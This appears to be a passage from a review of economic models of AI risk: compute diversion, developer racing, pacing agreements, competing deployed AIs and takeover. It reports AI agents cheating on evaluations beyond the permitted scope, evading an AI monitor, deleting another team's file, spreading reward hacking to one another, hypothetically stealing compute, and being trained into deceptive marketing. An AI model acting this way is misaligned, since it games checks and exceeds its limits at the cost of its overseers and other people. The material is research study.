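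Pinter also asked Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose central guesses for diversion were between 4 and 6.5 percent. The cheating rate and the diversion estimate don't contradict each other, because a run counts as cheating however little of its computing power goes into the cheat. If a model cheats in 62.8 percent of runs and each cheat takes 2 percent of the run's computing power, it diverts 1.3 percent of capacity. If another model cheats in only 0.8 percent of runs but uses all of their computing power to do so, it diverts 0.8 percent. A nearly eightyfold difference in cheating rates would then correspond to less than a twofold difference in diversion.

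The harm from cheating needn't depend on the computing power it uses either. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, as Faisal describes it, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. Deleting a file takes almost no computing power, so *b* would be close to zero even though the deletion harms the other team.

Some cheating even saves computing power. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found that AI models taking a cybersecurity test searched the internet for published solutions, which presumably takes less computing power than working them out. In Pinter's model, an AI diverts less when useful computing power becomes more valuable. But if a shortcut frees up computing power, the same rise in value would make the AI more likely to take it.

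Cheating rates also depend on the test. Kouremetis gave 22 models the same 23 tasks with increasingly strict instructions, and the rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, though the instructions had the opposite effect on four of the models. The UK's AI Security Institute counts a run as cheating if the model goes outside the permitted scope or does something the rules prohibit. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that the rate on the institute's cybersecurity tests was 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. The institute treats its estimates as lower bounds because the AI monitor that checks for cheating may miss some.

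These measurements are good evidence that an AI can value something like a proxy score, since many agents cheat even when their instructions forbid it. But they don't show whether market prices discourage agents from diverting computing power. Testing that would require measuring how much they divert, and whether they divert less when their legitimate work becomes more valuable.

### An AI that cares about profit and can't take more capacity

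Prices restrain the AI only because it values its firm's profit. If it gave profit no weight, it would divert all its computing power, whatever happened to wages. In the example with three equilibria, the low-diversion equilibrium would disappear if the AIs put only 16 percent less weight on profit, as it does when ψ rises above 0.0272. Pinter suggests that an AI might value profit because the firm's revenue pays for its computing power. That reason would hold only while the AI couldn't get computing power another way.

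The AIs also take wages and risk as given, which would be unrealistic if one provider's AI made decisions for many firms. Such an AI would take into account that diversion lowers the wages all its firms pay, which makes diversion more attractive, and raises the chance of a loss to all of them, which makes it less attractive. In the example with three equilibria, where the loss is near-total, a single AI running every firm would divert nothing. The risk is milder in the investment example, and the wage effect is larger than the risk effect, so putting more firms under one AI would increase diversion.

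In the basic model, AIs influence one another only through wages and the common risk. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found more direct influence in experiments with more than 20,000 agents. When agents could see that a teammate had cheated and that the cheat had been accepted, 94 percent of them cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. If seeing others cheat raises the weight an agent puts on its own proxy score, it creates a second feedback. If strong enough, this feedback could produce several equilibria without any common loss, and price changes might be too slow to stop it.

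Finally, the AI in the model can only divide up the capacity its owner provides. It can't use other firms' computers or stop its owner from switching off some of the firm's own. Suppose one AI in the low-diversion equilibrium could steal computing power at a cost to itself of 0.05 per unit, including the risk of punishment. Diverting its own firm's capacity costs it at least 0.17 per unit in lost profit, so it would divert none of it and steal 0.36 units for its proxy task. If stealing cost 0.01 per unit, it would steal 2.2 units, more than twice what its firm owns. In both cases, its owner would see all of the firm's capacity used for work, and a change in wages wouldn't affect the theft as long as stealing remained cheaper than diverting.

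## Competition between developers and between deployed AIs

Each firm in Pinter's model is too small to affect the others on its own, and none is trying to beat a rival. By contrast, only a few companies develop the most capable AI models, and each has a reason to cut safety work if that lets it finish first. AIs already in use face a different pressure, because their owners tune them to win customers or to serve one user at other people's expense. A rule that slowed development would ease the pressure on developers but not on AIs already in use.

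### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's *s* is also the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e*, also between 0 and 1, measures enmity between teams. Teams with very similar goals have an *e* near 0, because they hardly mind who wins.

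Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. With *n* teams, each one chooses a safety level of

μ/(*ne*),

or 1 if that is smaller. If the teams instead know all the capabilities, what matters is the leader's advantage over the second team, Δ. The leader can choose a safety level of up to Δ/*e*. If it chose a higher one, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking.

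The table shows the chance of disaster when μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity, *e* | Nobody knows the capabilities | Everyone knows the capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

A disaster is more likely when there are more teams and less likely when their goals are more similar. Knowledge about rivals raises the risk in every row, because teams that know they are in a close race cut safety to almost nothing. The extra caution of leaders who know they are far ahead doesn't offset this. Risk also falls when skill matters more relative to corner-cutting. For example, if μ is 2 instead of 1, two uninformed teams with *e* = 1 choose full safety.

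In this model, each extra team brings its own capability. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Even when the industry's total resources are fixed, splitting them among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed and makes disaster more likely if one of the firms succeeds.

They also find that above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI) to leave them worse off. This can make sense if losing the race is even worse. If AGI is worth −1 to the firm that builds it and −3 to its rival, both firms would prefer that nobody built it, but a firm that expects its rival to succeed does better by building it first. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious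 public competitor can improve welfare, but only in some circumstances.

### When firms would slow down without being forced

Teams in these models can't respond to a rival that slows down, but real companies might. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for companies to pace the frontier, which means slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research can catch up. Leaders of rival companies soon voiced support. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention.

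Each firm continually chooses a speed between 0 and 1, and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed *g* < 1. If the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms face a hazard rate λ of a disaster that ends their profits forever. A firm's profit grows at rate *a* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *b* with its rival's, where *a* > *b*.

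Suppose the hazard λ is the same at any distance above the threshold, and both firms start at the threshold. If both race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*), but they face the hazard, so racing together is better for both if λ is below that difference. If a firm's rival always races, the firm gains by slowing down for a while when λ is above (1 − *g*)*a*.

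Take *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.3 and *g* = 0.6, with time in years. The cutoffs are then 0.08 and 0.20.

- If λ is below 0.08, the firms can't sustain permanent pacing, even by threatening to race if the other one does.
- If λ is between 0.08 and 0.20, both pacing and racing are equilibria.
- If λ is above 0.20, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

In the middle range, firms may race even though both would be better off if both paced. With λ = 0.12 and a discount rate of 0.25, pacing is worth 7.7 times a firm's current yearly profit, and racing 5.9 times. But a firm that slows down alone soon loses its lead, and the hazard returns when its rival passes the threshold.

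When λ is below 0.08, the firms have no such problem because both want to race. Other people might not want them to, since at λ = 0.07 racing firms have a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster within ten years. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm loses only its profits in a disaster, and they note that firms that also cared about the harm to society would pace more readily. Their result is reassuring mainly about dangers large enough to worry shareholders.

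Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, to 0.04 and 0.10 if *g* rises to 0.8. But starting late makes cooperation harder. When capabilities are already far above the threshold, safety takes so long to catch up that the leader prefers to keep racing.

### Hidden capabilities

Pacing also depends on how soon firms can see each other's new capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh consider a version in which a new capability stays secret for a fixed time until the firm deploys it. A firm that secretly races during this time builds a lead that its rival can't undo. In the example with λ = 0.12, pacing survives a delay of up to 2.7 years, but with λ = 0.09 the longest delay it survives is about 8 months. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any delay.

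They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. This version counts only the risk from deployed models, so it leaves out accidents during internal testing, which evaluators might also help prevent.

The pacing model and Armstrong and colleagues' model reach different conclusions about information because the information is different. In the pacing model, a firm is careful because its rival will see if it isn't. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, where information makes things worse, teams learn how close the race is and then choose their safety level once, so they can't reward a rival for being careful.

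Better monitoring sometimes backfires, even in a game where firms can respond. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that advance at full speed until they stop for good. The hazard comes from developing new technology, so it ends when both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a certain date. If each firm finds out slowly enough, racing forever is also an equilibrium, because a firm gains too little by stopping.

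Each firm may also fear that its rival is irrational and will never stop racing. In one of the paper's examples, the hazard rate during the race is 1 per year and each firm thinks its rival has only about an 8 percent chance of being rational. If detecting a stop takes 3 years on average, the firms can still agree to stop together. If it takes 1 year, every equilibrium is an endless race, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped. If it takes 6 months, a firm is willing to stop first, since a rational rival will soon follow. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore destroy an agreement to stop, though a larger improvement would make the agreement unnecessary.

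All this assumes there is something definite to monitor. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that measurements of its capabilities are often inaccurate.

This problem came up when OpenAI proposed on November 30, 2026, that developers agree on capability limits and exceed each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the suggested measure of capability was how well a model predicts text. Anthropic replied on December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

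In the pacing model, an agreed limit could help firms in the middle range settle on pacing instead of racing. Firms below the lower cutoff would break the limit unless somebody enforced it. A measure that firms can game has much the same effect as a long delay before deployment, because a firm can race while appearing to comply.

### How much faster competition makes development

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to quantify the race between AI developers. The model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each choose what share of their computing power to spend on capability research. Going slower gives safety research more time. A catastrophe at any company destroys what all three have at stake. If there is no catastrophe, one company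 wins a commercial prize. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a company's odds against that rival by 2.5.

Gan asks how much an extra month of delay has to reduce the cumulative hazard before a company will accept it. For *N* competing companies, the answer is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start helps in winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three companies, this comes to about 8.3 percentage points, which has three parts:

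- 0.25 points come from discounting, since every company would like its income sooner.
- 0.5 points arise because each company counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed creates, which is an externality.
- 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize.

A rule that set the same research share for all three would leave only the first part, because no company could gain a lead. The table shows what happens when Gan removes one or both of the other parts.

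| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Removing only the contest achieves 91 percent of the common rule's reduction in risk. If the externality is removed first, removing the contest accounts for only 39 percent of that reduction. The contest and the externality strengthen each other, because a company that ignores two thirds of the hazard gives relatively more weight to the prize. It therefore makes little sense to attribute a fixed percentage of the danger to the prize alone.

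These figures illustrate a scenario and are not estimates. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes the 50 percent research share and sets κ to whatever value makes racing companies choose that share. The contest's large share of the 8.3 points results mostly from this calibration. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest's share of the reduction, averaged over the two orders of removal, falls from 65 to 44 percent.

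The best common rule comes close to banning capability research. The version that delays takeoff by at most a year may be closer to what companies would accept, but it still leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

Restraint by one company helps much less. If it alone adopts the 0.06 percent share, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. The chance of catastrophe rises with the number of racing companies, from 53 percent with two to 81 percent with four.

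Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on September 29, 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed. If audits led every company to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, the companies would use part of the extra safety to go faster, raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent, but with a common rule and the same safety effort it would be 4 percent. Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, which is right within the model, but the drop in risk would still be a large benefit.

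A more surprising remedy is for every company to publish its capability research immediately. No company could then get ahead, and each company's research would speed up all the others, so in the model companies slow to the same pace as under the common rule. Gan concedes that real companies publish late and keep some findings private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish.

### An experiment with human players

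In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online and analyzed the choices of 338, who played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Each round from the fifth on had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, and players who tied got 50 each.

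A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was proportional to how often they had chosen unsafe development, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time in both of the other groups. The 56 percent is striking in the group with a maximum risk of 90 percent. There, in a race of average length, two players who always chose unsafe development would expect about 7 units each, while two who always chose safe development would get 59. In the 10 percent group, the unsafe pair would do slightly better than the safe pair, with 61 units each, so unsafe choices didn't make the players jointly worse off.

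Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that players' general attitudes to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and it had a higher proportion of South Africans than the 60 percent group (69 against 23 percent), so its higher rate may be partly due to who took part.

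The main findings come from analyses that were not planned in advance. The clearest is that the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen unsafe development in the previous round. The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. After rounds in which both players had been safe, falling behind was associated with more unsafe choices, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, the estimated association was slightly negative.

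The experiment also lacks the externality central to the race models, because a setback hurts only the player who took the risk. The results suggest that people copy a rival's risk-taking even when a setback would hurt only them, but they can't show how people would behave if a disaster hit everyone.

### AIs that compete for an audience

Competition between deployed AIs can do harm even if nobody is racing to build a more powerful AI. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimized language models to win over simulated audiences in three settings. The title refers to trading alignment for success in competition.

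| Setting | Gain | Accompanying harm |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Election campaigns | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behavior |

This happened even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. The percentages are relative increases, so their importance depends on the starting rate. A 188.6 percent increase would raise a rate of 1 percent to 2.9 percent, and a rate of 10 percent to 29 percent.

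The audience's approval is a proxy, and training for it seems to have led the models to raise it with falsehoods. A monopolist that tuned its AI for sales could get the same result. Competition gives a company a reason to continue after noticing the problem, because if it gives up the extra 6.3 percent in sales, it may lose those customers to a company that doesn't. Unlike the populations in Ely and Szentes's model, these AIs can do growing harm without copying themselves.

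### AIs that each serve one user

Even if every AI is honest and does exactly what its user wants, the users can end up worse off when their AIs draw on the same resource. In a shared well, for example, each unit of water might be worth 10 minus the total number of units taken, because heavy use lowers the quality. A single AI acting for everyone would take 5 units, for a total value of 25. Two AIs that each serve one user would take 6.7 units between them, for a total value of 22, and five would take 8.3 units, for a total value of 14. Each AI ignores the damage to the other users' water, so in Korinek and Balwit's terms the AIs have direct alignment but lack social alignment.

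In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and colleagues (2026) found that groups in four simulated settings with shared resources did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. One drawback of a single agent is that everyone depends on its being aligned with the whole group.

### When competition helps the user

Consulting several AIs can also protect a user from each one's bias. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) studies a user who consults several AIs, each misaligned in a different way. The user can do about as well as with one perfectly aligned AI if the user's utility is close to a weighted average of the AIs' objectives.

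Suppose a patient wants advice on medical treatment. One AI works for a clinic and values the patient's welfare plus the amount the patient spends. Another works for an insurer and values the patient's welfare minus that amount. The average of the two objectives is the patient's welfare, so any change that makes the patient better off must raise at least one AI's score. That AI has a reason to propose the change, even if neither AI would be trustworthy alone.

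The condition fails if the AIs share a bias. If both worked for clinics, every weighted average of their objectives would still reward spending, and consulting a third clinic's AI wouldn't help. Adding AIs makes the condition easier to meet only if their biases offset one another. The AIs also have to compete, because otherwise the clinic and the insurer could agree to hide a cheap treatment from the patient and share the gains.

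The condition may well fail for El and Zou's sellers. Each wants the customer to buy from its own company, but all of them gain from exaggerating what their products can do. A customer who compares their claims might learn each product's faults from rival sellers, but not a fault that all the products share.

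## Growth models that include an AI takeover

Even if developers stopped racing one another, society would still have to decide how much risk to accept for the wealth AI could bring. In Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma*, a social planner makes this choice.

In Jones's model, a planner chooses how long to use an AI. While the AI is in use, consumption grows at a rate *g* and humanity faces a hazard rate *h* of extinction. To keep the problem simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger occur at once, after which consumption stays constant forever if humanity survives.

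### When to stop

Let *u*(*c*) be the utility of a year of life at consumption *c*, with the utility of being dead set to zero. Another year of AI raises consumption by *gc*, and each extra unit of consumption adds *u*′(*c*) to utility. It also brings a chance *h* of losing *u*(*c*) altogether. The planner should therefore continue as long as *gcu*′(*c*) is larger than *hu*(*c*), or

*g* > *h* × *v*, where *v* = *u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)).

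Here *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Population size and the discount rate multiply both sides equally, so they cancel.

Jones puts *v* at about 6 in the United States, where standard estimates value a year of life at around $250,000 and the average person consumes around $40,000 a year. If growth is 10 percent and the hazard is 1 percent, the planner should continue until *v* reaches 10. How long that takes depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ.

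If today's consumption is 1, logarithmic utility (γ = 1) is 6 + log *c*, and *v* equals utility. For *v* to rise from 6 to 10, consumption has to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years. The chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent. With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/*c* and *v* is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57 percent higher than today. That takes 4.5 years, with a 4 percent chance of extinction over that time.

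The two answers differ so much because utility has a ceiling in the second case. People today already have a utility of 6, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so taking the risk could always bring a large gain.

The table shows how the answers change with the hazard, keeping growth at 10 percent.

| Hazard per year | Years of use, γ = 1 | Total risk, γ = 1 | Years of use, γ = 2 | Total risk, γ = 2 |
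|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 | 50% | 11 | 5% |
| 1% | 40 | 33% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 1.5% | 6.7 | 10% | 0.9 | 1% |
| 2% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

At a hazard of 2 percent, the planner stops at once whatever the value of γ, since 2 percent times 6 is more than 10 percent. At lower hazards, a safer AI can lead the planner to accept more total risk, because it is worth using for longer. If an AI is twice as dangerous but brings twice the growth, the planner accepts the same total risk in half the time. This last case matters because, as Jones points out, the AIs that could raise living standards most are also the most likely to threaten our existence.

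People with different levels of consumption would disagree about whether to take the gamble, even if they agreed on the odds. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the average has a *v* of 2.5 and would accept a hazard of up to 4 percent for 10 percent growth. Someone who consumes twice the average has a *v* of 13 and would refuse a hazard of 1 percent for the same growth.

### Infinite wealth and longer lives

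In Jones's second model, the risk of extinction comes all at once, when people adopt the AI. Without the AI, consumption grows at 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With it, consumption grows at 10 percent a year or becomes infinite immediately, and mortality stays the same or halves. The table gives the largest chance of extinction the planner would accept.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
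|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When utility has a ceiling, infinite consumption is worth little more than 10 percent growth. Longer lives are worth far more, because they add years at nearly full utility, while extra consumption only improves years that are already good. Death from disease and death from AI are the same loss to a person, so a fall in one risk can offset a rise in the other.

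A rough calculation reproduces the result. Jones discounts the future at 1 percent a year after allowing for births. Adding mortality of 1 percent gives 2 percent, so if we ignore growth in consumption, the future is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years of today's utility. Halving mortality raises this to 1/0.015, or 67 years. A 75 percent chance of 67 years is worth 50 years, so the planner would accept a 25 percent chance of extinction in exchange for longer lives alone.

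These figures compare using the AI now with never using it, so I would not read them as limits on the risk society should accept, and neither does Jones. He concedes that it may be better to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Suppose the AI would halve mortality but carries a 20 percent risk today. In the rough calculation, using it now is better than never using it, but waiting ten years is better still if the risk falls below about 19 percent by then. If the risk is 10 percent today, it has to fall below about 7 percent. A smaller fall is enough in the first case because 20 percent is near the cutoff, where the AI is barely worth having and a delay loses almost nothing.

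### How much to spend on safety

A planner who can't prevent the AI might still pay to make it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. American regulators value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per capita.

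The best amount to spend on safety depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In the baseline, the AI brings a one-time extinction risk of 1 percent in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The planner counts only people alive today. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

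| Assumption | Best share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Planner also counts one future generation | 29.5% |

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including an initial risk anywhere between 0 and 2 percent. The best share to spend averaged 8.1 percent, but in a third of the runs the best policy was to spend nothing, because the risk was too small or too hard to reduce. Jones estimates that the first dollar buys about $3 worth of safety in the baseline. If the initial risk were 0.1 percent, that dollar would buy about 30 cents' worth.

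Jones argues convincingly that lives are valuable enough to justify large sums. The weak point is how effective the spending would be. Nobody has measured this, and Jones tries almost every value from useless to nearly perfect. The average of 8.1 percent therefore reflects the ranges chosen for the simulation as much as anything known about AI safety. It supports the claim that spending close to nothing needs a justification more strongly than the claim that 8 percent is the right amount.

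### Can faster growth make people safer?

The planner in *The A.I. Dilemma* can avoid all danger by leaving the AI switched off. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) object in *Existential Risk and Growth* that halting technological progress isn't safe if dangerous technology, such as nuclear weapons, already exists.

Suppose the annual hazard of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology, and the world spends 50 years at a hazard of 0.1 percent and 50 years at 0.4 percent before becoming safe. Its chance of surviving is e^(−0.25), or 78 percent. If technology advances twice as fast, each stage lasts 25 years and the chance rises to 88 percent. People living through the change would see the hazard rise sooner, and might wrongly conclude that faster progress had made them less safe. If the world never becomes safe, a catastrophe is certain at either speed.

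Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the danger would eventually pass because people will give up more consumption for safety as they get richer. Let *A* be the most that people could consume with current technology, and *x* the share they do consume, with the rest given up for safety. In the paper's main simulation, the hazard is proportional to *A* × *x*². If *A* doubles and people consume the same share, the hazard doubles. If they keep their old level of consumption instead, *x* halves and so does the hazard.

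At first the planner gives up no consumption for safety, because consumption is scarce and the future isn't yet worth much. Later, extra consumption matters less and the future is worth more, so the planner gives up more and more of it for safety. The hazard therefore rises and then falls, a pattern that Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the older Kuznets curve for inequality. In the simulation, which starts in 1949 and uses γ = 1.5, the hazard is about 0.1 percent a year today and starts to fall around the middle of this century, and humanity has a 65 percent chance of surviving from now on. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

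Survival is possible in this model only if γ is above 1. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), the hazard eventually falls in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is time, so the total hazard grows without limit. When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, which makes people reluctant to gamble on AI and willing to spend enough on safety to survive.

### Why AI might be an exception

The result requires safety to keep up when technology speeds up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example where it doesn't. The hazard is *A*/(1 + *t*)², so protection improves over time at the same pace however fast technology, *A*, advances. If *A* grows like the square root of 1 + *t*, the yearly hazards add up to 2 and the chance of survival is 14 percent. If *A* grows like (1 + *t*)^1.5, they add up to infinity and the chance of survival is zero.

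After Aschenbrenner posted an early draft of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* online in 2019, a commenter raised the argument that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, so slower growth leaves more time to work out how to build it safely. Another pointed out that if AI arrives within 50 to 100 years, the long-term benefits of being rich may never materialize. I find the second objection more serious, since people can't buy safety with wealth they no longer control. Commenters also doubted that competing countries would behave like a single planner, and the same doubt applies to AI developers racing each other.

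The danger may also come from developing a technology rather than from having it. If ten risky experiments each have a 1 percent chance of ending the world, the total risk is just under 10 percent whether they take ten years or a hundred. Stopping the experiments would lower the risk, but slowing them down would not, unless hurrying makes each one more dangerous, in which case there is a best speed.

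Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that the safest growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people richer and safer. Suppose the world needs 100 steps to reach safety and takes *s* steps a year. Existing technology adds a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, and new development adds 0.1 percent × *s*². The total risk is 18 percent at one step a year, 22 percent at either half a step or two steps, and 35 percent at four steps. The conclusion is about technology in general. If most of the danger from superintelligence lies in the first attempt, it doesn't imply that developers should build one sooner.

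### Adopting slowly in order to learn

The models so far assume that the planner knows the hazard. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a society that learns how dangerous a technology is while different sectors adopt it. They find that adoption should be gradual, usually slow at first and then faster.

The reason to adopt a technology gradually is clearest when the damage it might do is irreversible. Suppose a technology has an 80 percent chance of being safe, in which case it is worth 10 in its first year and 100 afterward. Otherwise it does permanent damage of 500. Adopting it everywhere at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 110 − 0.2 × 500, or −12. If a tenth of the economy tries it for a year first, both the first year's benefit and the damage are a tenth as large, and the expected value is 0.8 × 101 − 0.2 × 50, or about 71. If people could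 undo most of the damage, reducing it from 500 to 20, adopting everywhere at once would be slightly better.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that when the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth is a reason to adopt the technology more slowly, because it makes the technology more harmful.

This is good advice for many harms from AI, such as fraud or mistakes in hospitals, but it works less well for takeover. A trial in a tenth of the economy reveals little about an AI that would behave well until it was strong enough to win, and a single AI could be dangerous wherever it runs. Years without a catastrophe are also not very informative. If the annual hazard is equally likely to be zero or 2 percent, ten such years lower the probability that it is 2 percent only from 50 to 45 percent.

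### A tree of outcomes

These models go straight from technology to extinction, with no step for AI takeover. *The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, adds that step. It starts with transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people, and covers four questions in turn: whether this AI arrives, whether it then takes over the most important decisions, whether it is misaligned when it does, and, if it is aligned at first, whether it is impossible to correct later.

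Write the probabilities of answering yes as *p*₁ to *p*₄, each assuming that the story has got that far. The probability of doom, meaning extinction or permanent disempowerment, is then

*p*₁ × *p*₂ × [*p*₃ + (1 − *p*₃) × *p*₄].

If all four probabilities are 50 percent, the chance of doom is 19 percent. Growiec and Prettner stress that their numbers are illustrations and that nobody has asked experts for the separate probabilities. These matter because very different futures can have nearly the same chance of doom. The table compares the 50 percent case with one in which AI is certain to arrive, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are 30 percent, and *p*₄ is 50 percent.

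| Outcome | Growth | What happens to people | All 50% | AI certain to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transformative AI | About 1.75% a year | Life goes on much as before | 50% | 0% |
| AI without takeover | Faster, but no explosion | They stay in charge | 25% | 70% |
| Takeover by an aligned AI that stays correctable | Perhaps 20–30% a year | They survive and enjoy the growth | 6% | 10.5% |
| Takeover by a misaligned AI | Fast, but not for people | They die at once | 12.5% | 9% |
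| Takeover by an aligned AI that can't be corrected | Fast until disaster | They prosper, then die | 6% | 10.5% |

Growiec and Prettner describe several ways to reach the last two rows. The AI may not care about people at all, like the paperclip maximizer. Its objective may leave out something people need, such as fresh water, and they then survive only until the AI finds a way to do without it. Or the objective may include something lethal, such as a new drug that is blissful and addictive. Growth may have side effects that the AI ignores because its goals were fixed before anyone knew of the danger. Finally, the AI may stop working after people have forgotten how to live without it.

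The side effects reverse Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result. Suppose the hazard is ε times the logarithm of consumption, and the AI never spends on safety. If consumption starts at bare subsistence and grows at rate *g*, humanity survives for √(π/(2ε*g*)) years on average. With ε = 0.001, that is 177 years at 5 percent annual growth and 72 years at 30 percent. Growiec and Prettner expect that an AI would start spending on safety, as a human planner would, if people could correct it.

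### Why fast growth is supposed to require a takeover

The growth rates come from Growiec's theory in *The economics of transformative AI*, a February 2026 talk that shares its title with Korinek's. In this theory, all production needs hardware, which performs physical actions, and software, which supplies the instructions and includes human thought. Each is of little use without the other. For example, a factory whose engineers can direct only 100 robots gains nothing from buying 100 more.

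As long as humans have to do some of the thinking, growth depends on making human thought more productive. In the talk, this leads to steady growth, or to stagnation if discoveries get harder to make. If computers can do all the thinking, new robots can direct themselves, output grows as fast as the stock of computing power, and workers' share of income falls toward zero. A new kind of hardware could make output grow even faster.

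Growiec and Prettner conclude that explosive growth requires an AI takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold back growth. They count political, military and managerial decisions among the tasks that computers would have to take over, and they think competition would push firms and governments to hand over these decisions.

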